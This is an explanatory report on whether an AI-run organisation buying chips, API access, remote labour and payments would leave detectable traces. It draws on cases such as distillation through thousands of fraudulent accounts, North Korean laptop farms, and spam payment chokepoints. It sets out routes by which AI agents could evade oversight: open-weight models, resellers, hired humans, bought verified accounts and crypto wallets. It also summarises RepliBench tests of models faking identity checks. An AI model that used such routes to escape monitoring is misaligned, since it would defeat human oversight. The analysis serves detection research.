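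The security company Silent Push had described the scheme in January 2025, calling it "infrastructure laundering". Its researchers used public records of each website's internet address to find that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Amazon said that Funnull had obtained its accounts by fraud and that Amazon was already suspending them. Most of the addresses were offline by the time Silent Push published, but Funnull kept acquiring new ones every few weeks.

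Funnull rented web hosting rather than AI chips, but someone could resell chip time in the same way. The scam sites were easier to trace than most rented compute because they had to be public to attract victims, and the victims complained. An AI-run organisation using resold chips for internal work would have no public website running on them for a researcher to find.

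## What traces do API access and software purchases leave?

A company that sells API access to its own AI model can read what customers use it for, because its servers receive each request as text and send back the answer. Companies that rent out chips usually can't read what their customers do with them. An AI-run organisation that relied on someone else's model would send the seller much of its decision-making, including its plans and the instructions its AI systems give one another.

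### What the seller of a model can see

An API seller knows when each request came, which account sent it, how long it was and what internet address it came from. It can also look for links between accounts. If 200 accounts share a payment card and all stop sending requests at the same moment, they probably belong to one customer. A cloud company could make some of the same comparisons, but usually couldn't compare what the customers were asking for.

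A model provider therefore has a better chance than any other supplier of recognising an AI-run organisation. If requests to choose a supplier or approve an invoice arrived day and night with no human comment between them, that would suggest software was running the business. It wouldn't prove it, because a manager might review every decision afterwards, and ordinary companies use AI agents for the same work. Some providers also promise business customers that they won't keep requests for long.

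Hardly any of this information reaches outsiders. Unlike exporters, model providers have no general duty to tell a public authority what their customers ask for. A court can order a provider to hand over records if someone already suspects a customer. Otherwise, outsiders mostly learn about covert buyers when a provider decides to publish something.

### The 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of secretly using the American company's Claude models to improve their own. They allegedly used distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic said these three had broken its terms of service. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers allegedly went through resellers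 and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer.

| Developer | Exchanges | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
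| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Single accounts were less revealing because they averaged fewer than 700 exchanges and many of their requests looked harmless, such as asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The pattern became clear only when tens of thousands of variations of such requests arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones from other customers.

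Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns had run before it noticed them. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

The same methods would probably work less well on an AI-run organisation. Distillation involves repetitive requests, which are easier to spot than the varied requests of a working business. Anthropic also identified two of the three developers partly through their staff, and an organisation run mostly by software would have few staff to identify.

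### Later accusations

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a House committee eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google has also reported disrupting attempts to copy its Gemini models.

Publicity did not stop the campaigns. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic alleged to US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which one programmer using an AI coding tool could easily match.

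Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another.

The NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), and dated the activity to at least late 2024. If they are right, it had gone on for more than a year before Anthropic's February announcement. Their chronology isn't fully reliable, since they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, before OpenAI released it. The agencies said the companies spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. They urged model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what each had seen.

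Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic holds the logs and has published mainly totals and examples. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for controls on chip exports. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that distillation was common in the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese technology.

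A buyer of API access may also leave a detailed record in the logs of a company it has never dealt with. Anthropic says that over ten days, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own model's. One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, had loaded surveillance-camera data about a single person. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests that contained working login details for a Russian government database.

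A provider that finds suspicious accounts can close them or keep watching. Anthropic says it tries to trace them to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. The three agencies suggest another response, which is to subtly alter the answers to make them less useful for training. The customer would keep paying without knowing that the answers had been altered.

Some of the same Chinese companies can also buy openly. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Financial Times, as cited in the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The sales were legal, and the public learned of them from a newspaper. An AI-run organisation that broke no rules could buy in the same way, and its provider would have little reason to investigate it.

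### Unofficial resellers

A reseller of API access handles every request and answer, so it can read or change both. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied sellers that offer access to well-known models without the developers' permission, often in countries where the developers don't sell. They checked the code that academics had published with papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used AI models through an API, 21 had used an unofficial seller.

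Zhang and colleagues searched for the same internet addresses elsewhere and found 17 sellers, which researchers had used for 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of them, and only one seller had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up the study. The count includes only sellers that left a trace in public code, and a private company would have no reason to publish its code.

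Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 models offered by three of the sellers. Eleven failed a check of whether the answers came from the advertised model. At two sellers, the answers from "GPT-5" matched those of a small, freely available model. Such a match is hard to explain if the seller was passing requests to OpenAI, though it is not proof of substitution.

Uren reports that Chinese customers pay as much as 70–90% less than the official price. The sellers can afford this partly because they substitute cheaper models and sell logs of their customers' requests to AI developers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such logs. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller behind a shell company, apparently to collect the logs itself.

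A buyer can hide its name from the model provider by using a reseller, but the reseller then has a second record, which it may sell. The buyer may also get a weaker model than it paid for, which would be a serious problem for an organisation that leaves its decisions to the model.

### Stolen access keys

An access key is a string of characters that a provider uses to identify which account to bill. Programmers sometimes leave keys in public web pages by mistake. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) scanned about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys and other credentials for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. The credentials had been visible for an average of 12 months. After Demir and colleagues alerted the website owners, about half of the credentials disappeared within two weeks, which suggests that many owners hadn't known about them.

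The total number of leaked keys is much larger. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 leaked keys and passwords for AI services in 2025, up 81% from 2024. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaks. Many of these keys may also no longer work. In Demir and colleagues' scan, only 181 of 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys worked.

If someone uses a stolen API key, the provider's records point to the key's owner. The owner may notice an unexpected bill, but this can take a while. Anthropic describes an extortion group that used one stolen key for about three weeks.

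In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to produce illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. That December, it sued ten unidentified people. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of them, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the group had resold access to others. After Microsoft seized one of the group's websites under a court order, members began blaming one another, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers accusing others.

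### What the software bans on Russia cut off

Ordinary software usually leaves less of a record than a hosted model. The vendor knows about the sale, and if the program needs activation, it contacts the vendor's server, which can refuse the activation. A vendor that hosts the program can end the service at any time. But a copy on the customer's machine may keep working for years without contacting a server.

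Before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the German company SAP supplied business software to 53 of Russia's 100 largest companies, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Recorder. In December 2023 the EU banned supplying Russia with software for managing companies and for industrial design and manufacturing.

The US followed in June 2024, banning IT consultancy and design services for anyone in Russia, along with support and cloud services for the same kinds of software, according to the Federal Register. The ban took effect on 12 September, as Arnold & Porter's *New Sanctions and Export Controls Restrict Russia’s Access to IT Services* (2024) explains. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes a parallel BIS rule requiring a licence to export the software itself to end users in Russia.

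The bans were bound to affect cloud services, updates and support most, because the vendor has to keep supplying these. According to www1.ru's *Russia Lacks Domestic Programs to Replace Sanctioned Software for Large-Scale Production* (2023), even licences that Russian companies had already paid for would stop working. But in mid-2025 many companies were still running SAP programs they had already installed, without updates or support. The chairman of the steelmaker Severstal said building a Russian replacement would take more time and money than expected but was a matter of survival, according to Reuters' *Russian billionaire says replacement of SAP software is costly but essential* (2025).

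Copying also helped Russian users do without the vendors. Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022. Within about three months, Google searches there for ways to activate Windows 10 had risen by as much as 250%, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Demand Spikes for Pirated Microsoft Windows* (2022). In November 2024, more than 500,000 of 600,000 Russian users still used Visio, Microsoft's diagramming program, according to www1.ru's *Problems with Import Substitution of Microsoft Products Arise in Russia* (2024). Industry experts said companies often used illegal copies.

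According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian IT Sector Effectively Serves the Kremlin Despite Sanctions*, Russia still gets machinery for making weapons, and the latest software for it, mostly through companies in third countries. Some of these companies request software updates directly from the manufacturer. Each request gives the manufacturer another chance to become suspicious, although it sees only the intermediary's name.

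Estimates of how much foreign software remains in use in Russia vary with the method. Tunik-Fryz (2026), in *No equivalent*, reports that more than 70% of Russian companies still use some, based on a survey of just over 80 managers by Naumen, a Russian IT company. According to official figures in bne IntelliNews' *Russia is stripping out foreign-made software*, about 76% of the systems used by federal agencies and state-controlled companies were Russian at the end of 2025. Both figures could be right, because a company with one foreign program among dozens of Russian ones may count towards Naumen's 70%.

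This is the best count available. No customs office records a copied program or a download, so outsiders can't use trade figures as they do for restricted goods. They have to rely on surveys, web searches and information from a government that wants to show progress.

### Models without a seller

The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download a copy and run it on suitable hardware. The user needs no account and gets no bill, and the developer never sees the requests. A website may log the first download, but users can pass copies on to one another, and the developer can't recall those copies.

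Outsiders can sometimes find such a model in use. Zhang and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey of AI models running on publicly reachable servers. A survey like that wouldn't include models kept on private networks.

Open-weight models also make closing accounts less effective. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published weights for some of their models. If these models learned from Claude, anyone can download some of the capabilities extracted through the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic warns that such capabilities then spread beyond any single government's control.

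### How the three kinds of purchase do on the six tests

| Test | Hosted model | Licensed software | Freely copied software and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few sellers or passages | Few developers of the best models, but many unofficial resellers | Few for some specialised programs, many for common ones | No seller; anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| A record made by someone other than the buyer | Every request and answer, for as long as the provider keeps them | The sale, and often activations and updates | At most a download log |
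| A record outsiders can obtain | Rarely, unless the provider publishes it or a court orders it | Mostly indirect signs, such as surveys | Almost none |
| A named, answerable person | The provider; the customer may be fictitious or a theft victim | The vendor; the customer may be an intermediary | Perhaps the original developer, who doesn't know the user |
| Supply that can be refused or withdrawn | At any time, though the customer may open another account | Hosted services, updates and support, but often not an installed copy | No |
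| Use that can be inspected | By the provider, including the content | By the vendor if it hosts the program, otherwise on the customer's premises | Only by someone with access to the machine |

A hosted model does better on the second and sixth tests than anything in the Libyan order, but its provider is often the only party that can use the evidence. To find AI-run organisations, a government would have to ask providers to search their customers' requests. That would be far more intrusive than counting crates and would miss any organisation that could manage with an open-weight model.

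Such an organisation might have to accept a less capable model, much as many Russian companies make do with SAP programs that no longer get updates. It would still have to rent or buy chips to run the model, and those transactions would leave traces.

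## What traces does hired remote labour leave?

An organisation that rents its chips and runs a free model still can't do everything through software. Some contracts and official forms need a human signature, a bank may want to see a director on camera, and someone has to be at an address to receive a parcel. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can get round such limits by hiring people through online labour platforms. These people can drive, carry things and meet others.

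Hired labour ought to be easier to trace than a download, because workers have names, addresses, bank accounts and memories. The best evidence on whether it is comes from a scheme in which workers hid their identities from their employers.

### North Korea's remote workers

Thousands of North Korean (DPRK) IT workers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false or stolen identities. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by 11 governments, they probably earned $350–800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (March 2026) gives a figure of nearly $800 million for the same year, which matches the top of that range.

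The monitoring team estimates average pay at about $10,000 a month, so earnings on this scale would require roughly 3,000 to 7,000 workers. It counts only 1,000 to 1,500 in China, where most of the workers posted abroad live. Either many work from North Korea itself, where the government is building more facilities for them, or the team's estimate of average pay is too low.

Hired remote labour leaves physical and financial traces. An American company often sends a new remote employee a laptop, and it needs a bank account to pay into. North Korean workers can't collect a laptop from a US address themselves, so they pay local helpers to receive the laptops and keep them connected. A home or office that holds many of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

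### The laptop farm in Arizona

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her house in Litchfield Park, Arizona, until October 2023. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies, using 68 stolen identities. The workers logged in to the laptops from abroad. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Christina Chapman*, an FBI official explained that employers who checked their logs saw a US internet address and assumed nothing was wrong. The logs correctly recorded the laptop's location but gave no sign that the worker was somewhere else.

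Other records were more revealing. Wages went by direct deposit into Chapman's own accounts, and she forged payroll cheques in the names of the stolen identities. She also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. A customs officer could have noticed any of these parcels, as one might have noticed the centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

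Tax authorities received reports of much of the income under the names of the people whose identities the workers were using. With 309 companies and 68 identities, the average identity had between four and five employers. The tax authorities could have seen this pattern, though no single employer could. The people named on the forms could also notice something wrong. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) reports that they faced false tax liabilities, and that one could not get unemployment benefit because a worker was using the same Social Security number. In May 2024 the FBI advised anyone who received a tax form for a job they had never held to contact the business and the bureau.

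When agents searched Chapman's house, they seized more than 90 laptops. She had labelled each with a note of the company and stolen identity it was linked to, which helped her keep track of them and later gave prosecutors an inventory. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. Officials announcing the sentence did not explain what first led investigators to her. By the time of the search, she had been helping the workers for about three years and had charged them $176,850, about 1% of the $17.1 million the scheme brought in.

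Two other cases show how ordinary such jobs can look to each employer. The U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes laptop farms that brought in more than $5 million from over 100 companies. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports charges against two men accused of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. In all three cases, the average per company was around $43,000 to $55,000, or four to six months' pay at $10,000 a month, which would not stand out to a payroll department.

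### What gave workers away

The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other countries, lists warning signs. They include accounts whose holder's name differs from the name on the payment account, and identity documents used to open several accounts. Employers may find that a worker refuses video calls or seems to be a different person at different times of day. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds requests, soon after hiring, to send company equipment to a new address.

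Officials and lawyers consider these signs typical, but they don't establish what exposed any particular worker. Several appear only when someone compares two records that look harmless separately. A platform with thousands of accounts can make such comparisons more easily than a company that has hired one programmer. Similarly, Anthropic could connect accounts that would have looked innocent one at a time.

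The evidence is clearer on what happens when a helper is caught. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes Oleksandr Didenko, who managed laptop farms and created fake accounts for at least 300 North Korean workers. Soon after his arrest in Poland in 2024, workers lost jobs with at least two American companies because they could no longer reach the laptops. Western payment platforms also closed some workers' accounts, which delayed or blocked their wages. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians, each accused of laundering about $3.5 million.

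But the scheme has continued despite the loss of individual helpers. American authorities raided nearly 30 laptop farms across 16 states in 2025. In September 2026 they raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to Greig. The two men charged in October had allegedly been hosting laptops since 2019. By 2025 brokers in Ukraine were also selling North Koreans verified accounts and access to local laptops, so a worker who lost one helper could look for another.

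### When the employer is the one hiding

An AI-run organisation would be the employer rather than the worker, and the people it hired might not know that an AI ran it.

North Korea's scheme has recently begun to work this way too. According to an FBI notice quoted by Greig, North Koreans increasingly get jobs at Western companies and then hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, to do the work for a fraction of the salary. The North Koreans also pay Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings, ship packages, give fingerprints and take urine tests. They typically tell these recruits that they are East Asians who need a temporary presence in the US, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. Evidently, an employer can recruit plenty of people while hiding its identity from them.

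Hiring checks mostly help employers identify workers. An American employer has to verify a new employee's identity and right to work on a form called the I-9, though Holland & Knight warns that forged documents and local helpers can defeat this check. The employee has no equivalent form for finding out who runs the employer. A company register may list a director's name, but it won't show whether the director makes any decisions.

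### AI agents on a hiring site

In February 2026 a site called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people. An agent can post a job, choose a worker and arrange payment entirely through software. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 job posts publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through software channels, from 28 accounts. One account, named "Cursor Agent" after an AI coding tool, posted parts of a larger task. Another, "Clawdia", posted an urgent delivery job.

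Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that people were behind these posts, since a person can write a program that posts jobs. Some AI agents may also have been missed, because an agent can operate an ordinary web browser and pass for a human visitor. The count of 99 is therefore a minimum for automated posts, but it is not a count of AI employers.

Only 37 of the 303 jobs were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no worker recorded. One researcher applied for a small job following an Instagram page, did it and sent in a screenshot, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. Willing workers were plentiful, though. The site reported 539,000 registrations within two weeks. The median post drew 29 applications, and the median payment was $25 per worker. These figures come from the site's first month and may not reflect how AI agents hire now.

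Workers on the site could not reliably tell what type of employer they were working for. The site labels each employer by type, but 300 of the 303 posts carried the label "human", including all 99 that had come through software. The platform had better information about the employer than the worker did, because its servers gave account numbers different prefixes for the software channels and the web page.

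In this case outsiders could also get the information, because anyone could download the posts without logging in, including the job description, location, price and time of posting. Mehta and Deshkumar used them to find bursts of posts and identical wording across different accounts, both of which suggest automation. They also wrote seven simple rules for spotting abusive jobs, such as creating fake accounts. The rules flagged 52 posts, with one false alarm. But rules like these detect suspicious tasks, so they would not flag an AI-run organisation's request for someone to collect a parcel.

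### Payroll and tax records

A freelance platform normally holds the job description, messages and payments, which can give a fairly full account of what an employer wanted done. Tax records contain much less detail, but governments receive them without having to ask. When an American business pays a freelancer directly, it generally has to report payments above a minimum amount on Form 1099-NEC, which names both parties. For employees, the business reports wages and withholds tax.

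Of the records an AI-run organisation's purchases would leave, the tax form for hired labour is the closest match to a customs declaration, but it reveals much less about what the purchase is for. It gives an amount and two names, whereas a customs declaration describes the goods. It has no box for whether a person or a program made the hire. If the organisation went through a staffing agency, the payroll records might name only the agency.

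An AI-run company that obeyed the law would probably look like a small firm with a few contractors. Its wage bill might be unusually low for its revenue, but the same is true of many companies that own property or patents. Its cloud bill would make the low wages more striking, but the company would normally report that bill to the tax office only as part of a total for business expenses.

Of the six tests, labour does well on records and badly on scarcity. There are far too many possible workers and platforms to watch, and an employer that loses one freelancer can usually hire another. A platform can close the employer's account, but the employer may open a second one. The worker is a named person whom investigators can question, which is more than they usually get from a rented server, though the employer may still be a shell company. Inspection depends on what the worker has seen.

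### How much a worker can reveal

An organisation that hires people runs the same risk of informers as Khan's network did. The usual reply is that it can divide the work so finely that nobody learns much. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a chain in which a user instructs an AI agent and the agent instructs workers, which spreads responsibility among them. Similarly, Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers on RentAHuman see the description of their own task but not its purpose.

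Someone hired into a scheme they don't understand may never report it, yet still be very useful to investigators who already suspect something. Chapman told the FBI she had no idea that North Korea was involved. That may be untrue, since prosecutors said she deleted about ten Skype conversations with the workers when she learned of the raid. Either way, her house contained the laptops, the notes and the shipping records. Gerut reports that Chapman was so busy at one point that she hired two assistants, who were also potential witnesses.

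Splitting tasks also works better for some jobs than others. Someone who earns $25 for collecting a parcel learns almost nothing, but a person who hosts equipment for three years, or signs a company's accounts as its director, learns much more. Each time the organisation replaces that person with a stranger, it creates new paperwork. Some witnesses will not feel free to talk. According to the FBI notice quoted by Greig, North Koreans have hired people to go to the homes of laptop-farm operators and intimidate them.

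The comparison fails if the organisation is doing nothing illegal. Chapman was handling other people's identities and pay, which gave anyone who noticed a clear reason to call the police. A freelancer who discovers that the manager sending the assignments is an AI system may have no offence to report, and may not mind as long as the payments arrive.

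## Can payment and identity checks do for digital services what customs did for goods?

Freelancers, cloud companies and software vendors all expect payment, and most ask buyers to open an account first. Banks and card networks therefore handle purchases that never pass through customs. They keep records, have to know who their customers are, and can refuse to move the money. If digital services have any equivalent of a customs border, it is most likely at the point of payment.

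Payment checks, like borders, are useful only if they are hard to get around. The best evidence on whether people can avoid banks comes from online crime, because criminals have good reason to try.

### Three banks behind most spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the business behind spam email from the message to the bank, looking for the stage where spammers had the fewest alternatives. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion web links from spam. They visited the sites, picked out those selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders.

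One order began with an email advertising Viagra. The seller had registered the website's name in Russia and put the site on a server in Brazil. The payment page came from Turkey, and the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

In a card purchase, the seller's bank collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa's. Levchenko and colleagues identified the seller's bank for 76 of their orders and found only 13 banks. When they weighted the sellers by how much spam advertised them, three banks accounted for over 95% of the goods, and one of these, Azerigazbank, accounted for over 60%.

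Other stages were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised website names. But a seller could get a new name for less than a dollar, or a new server for $30 a month, almost at once. Arranging a new bank account took days or weeks. Using a middleman was a little faster, but middlemen held back part of the seller's takings in case of trouble. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months. Many of the sellers changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the study.

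Card payments also carry a code for the seller's line of business, the closest digital equivalent to the tariff code on a customs declaration. The criminals mostly used the right one. Every purchase of pirated software carried the code for software shops, and 85% of the pharmacy purchases carried the code for pharmacies. These codes were more accurate than the customs declaration at Kuala Lumpur airport that described AI servers as "computer components". Levchenko and colleagues suggest that the criminals used the right codes because Visa heavily fined banks whose customers disguised risky sales.

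### What happened when the card networks acted

In 2010 almost nobody was using this weakness against the sellers, but owners of drug and software brands soon began placing test orders and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 of the sales networks for two years and recorded what happened after each account fell out of use.

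| After the account went out of use | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used another account at the same bank | 67 | 5 |
| The seller used a different bank | 84 | 33 |
| No later order succeeded | 34 | 10 |

Nearly all the accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days, but most of the sellers then found another bank. Of the sellers whose accounts drew complaints, 21% stopped taking orders, compared with 18% of those nobody had complained about, so over the whole sample complaints led more sellers to change banks than to close. Changing banks was expensive, though, because a seller could forfeit the money its old bank had held back, in many cases more than $1 million.

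Pirated software was the exception. Six of the 16 accounts with complaints led to no further sales. The numbers are small, but McCoy and colleagues also read the sellers' forums, where one participant wrote that all the software programmes had closed. They attribute this to the campaign's persistence in going after every seller and every new account. The campaign against medicines was less consistent.

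The surviving sellers adapted by checking their customers. Some telephoned buyers before taking the money, and others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. They were trying to keep out investigators, but they also lost ordinary customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other sellers stopped offering the products of any company that had complained, so that it had no grounds to complain again.

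### A host with 23 ways to pay

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, which rented out servers and openly let customers use many of them for spamming and other abuse. The trade calls such a company a bulletproof host. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) examines MaxiDed's seized records, which cover more than seven years of orders and payments, to find where someone could have cut the company off.

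MaxiDed had no network of its own and offered servers that belonged to ordinary hosting companies. It sold mostly through 14 outside merchants and took 20% of each sale they made. MaxiDed and its merchants were therefore buying digital services from legitimate suppliers, as an AI-run organisation would.

MaxiDed's merchants bought from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half the servers sold for abuse, but the merchants could have turned to hundreds of others. Most merchants seem to have signed up as retail customers, not as resellers. Public address records are supposed to show when a host passes part of its network to someone else. Noroozian and colleagues checked a sample of the servers and found such an entry for only 24% of them, and none of the entries named MaxiDed.

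Payment was not much of a weak point either. MaxiDed supported 23 payment methods over the years, and customers used 20 of them. WebMoney, an online payment system, brought in about 44% of its $3.4 million revenue and Bitcoin about 39%. PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed to use in 2015, and the company dropped it in early 2018, after adding eight more cryptocurrencies. Noroozian and colleagues think that cutting off WebMoney could have hurt the company in its earlier years, but that the move to cryptocurrency had made this less promising. They did not study how far currency exchanges could have blocked the Bitcoin payments.

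The payment records were still useful to the police. Dutch officers had been tapping MaxiDed's main server for over two years, and they also obtained ten days of records for one of its WebMoney wallets. These matched 17 of the 31 WebMoney payments in MaxiDed's database for the same days. MaxiDed couldn't alter WebMoney's records, but the police had to know which wallet to ask about.

### Why the two studies differ

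Both studies found that servers are easy to replace. They disagree about payment, probably mainly because the customers were different. The spam shops sold to ordinary Western consumers, who expected to use Visa or Mastercard. MaxiDed's customers rented servers, often for abuse, and were willing to pay in WebMoney or Bitcoin. Bitcoin was also less than two years old when Levchenko and colleagues collected the spam they studied.

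The figures also measure different things. The 95% covers many sellers, weighted by how much each advertised, so it mostly reflects the heaviest advertisers. Noroozian and colleagues used the complete accounts of one company, which had had years to collect alternatives.

Later work on "booters" falls between the two. Booters charge a fee to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Most took PayPal until researchers began reporting their accounts and PayPal began seizing them. Krebs on Security (2015) reported that the share of leading booters still active fell from 70–80% to around 50% within a day or two, and eventually to about 10%. More than half a dozen switched to Bitcoin, which lost them many customers.

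There is better evidence on the booter vDOS, because someone hacked it and leaked its database. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reports that vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years. Its monthly revenue peaked at more than $42,000 just before PayPal acted, then fell to just over $20,000 (Krebs on Security, 2017). It remained profitable because it had hardly any costs.

*Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) used the same database to study individual customers and found that those who had paid through regulated companies were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Much of the damage therefore came from losing customers who could have kept buying but found Bitcoin too much trouble or didn't trust it. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how software would behave, because an AI system that already has a cryptocurrency wallet could pay in Bitcoin with little extra effort.

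### The bank's view of a buyer

All the pressure in these cases was on sellers. Someone placed a test order, identified the seller's account and complained. An AI-run organisation acquiring compute would be the buyer, and its supplier would be a respectable company whose bank had no reason to drop it. There is also no equivalent of the three banks behind the spam, because a buyer can get a card or an account from any of thousands of banks.

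The business code would not help much, since it describes the seller. A payment to a cloud company looks the same whether the customer is a games studio or a firm run by AI systems. A card payment also doesn't normally show how many chips the customer rented or for how long.

If an organisation pays all its bills from one account, its bank can see the payments to the cloud company, the model provider and the freelancers together, which none of those suppliers can. The bank could notice a customer renting from three data centres at once, while each data centre would know only about its own contract. But banks monitor accounts mainly for fraud, money laundering and sanctions breaches. Spending heavily on computing and little on wages doesn't suggest any of these, so the bank would have no obvious reason to report it.

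The identity check when the account opens may therefore matter more than the later payments, because that is when a bank insists on a named person.

### Can an AI system open an account?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has examined part of this question with *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without help. The system would have to obtain its own weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines and keep control of them. An AI-run organisation needs only some of these skills, but it does need to pay and to open accounts.

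In one task, the model signs up for an Amazon cloud account, with simulated confirmation by email and text message. In another, it must get past a simple know-your-customer check by producing a photo of a made-up identity card and a matching selfie.

The institute first tested seven models. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, or on 9 if only the hardest versions counted. The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing machines of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. All seven failed the identity check. Some drew crude versions of the card with basic graphics code. The institute expected later models to do much better, because image generators had improved since the test.

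The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. These 11 covered obtaining weights, obtaining compute, installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, whereas two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These rates cover all of those steps, so they do not measure how often models pass identity checks. The leading models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at the later steps.

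The tasks were simplified, and many of the services were simulations. A real bank may ask for a live video, compare the document with official records or look into where the money came from. But the newest models in these results date from 2025, and models have advanced a great deal since, so a check that stopped every model in the first round may not stop a current one.

Whether the model can pass by itself may not matter much, because an AI system could do what the North Korean workers did and buy a verified account or pay someone to appear on camera. A lawful AI-run company wouldn't need to deceive anyone, because its human director could open the account with a genuine passport and give the AI the password. The bank would then have no more information about who makes the decisions than the company register contains.

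### Paying without an account

Some purchases don't involve a bank. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, describes AI agents that control their own cryptocurrency wallets and spend from them without anyone approving each payment, though usually within preset limits. They mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens that the issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, normally one dollar. The stable value helps an agent compare what it spends with what it gets. The most common stablecoin for these payments is USDC, which the American company Circle issues.

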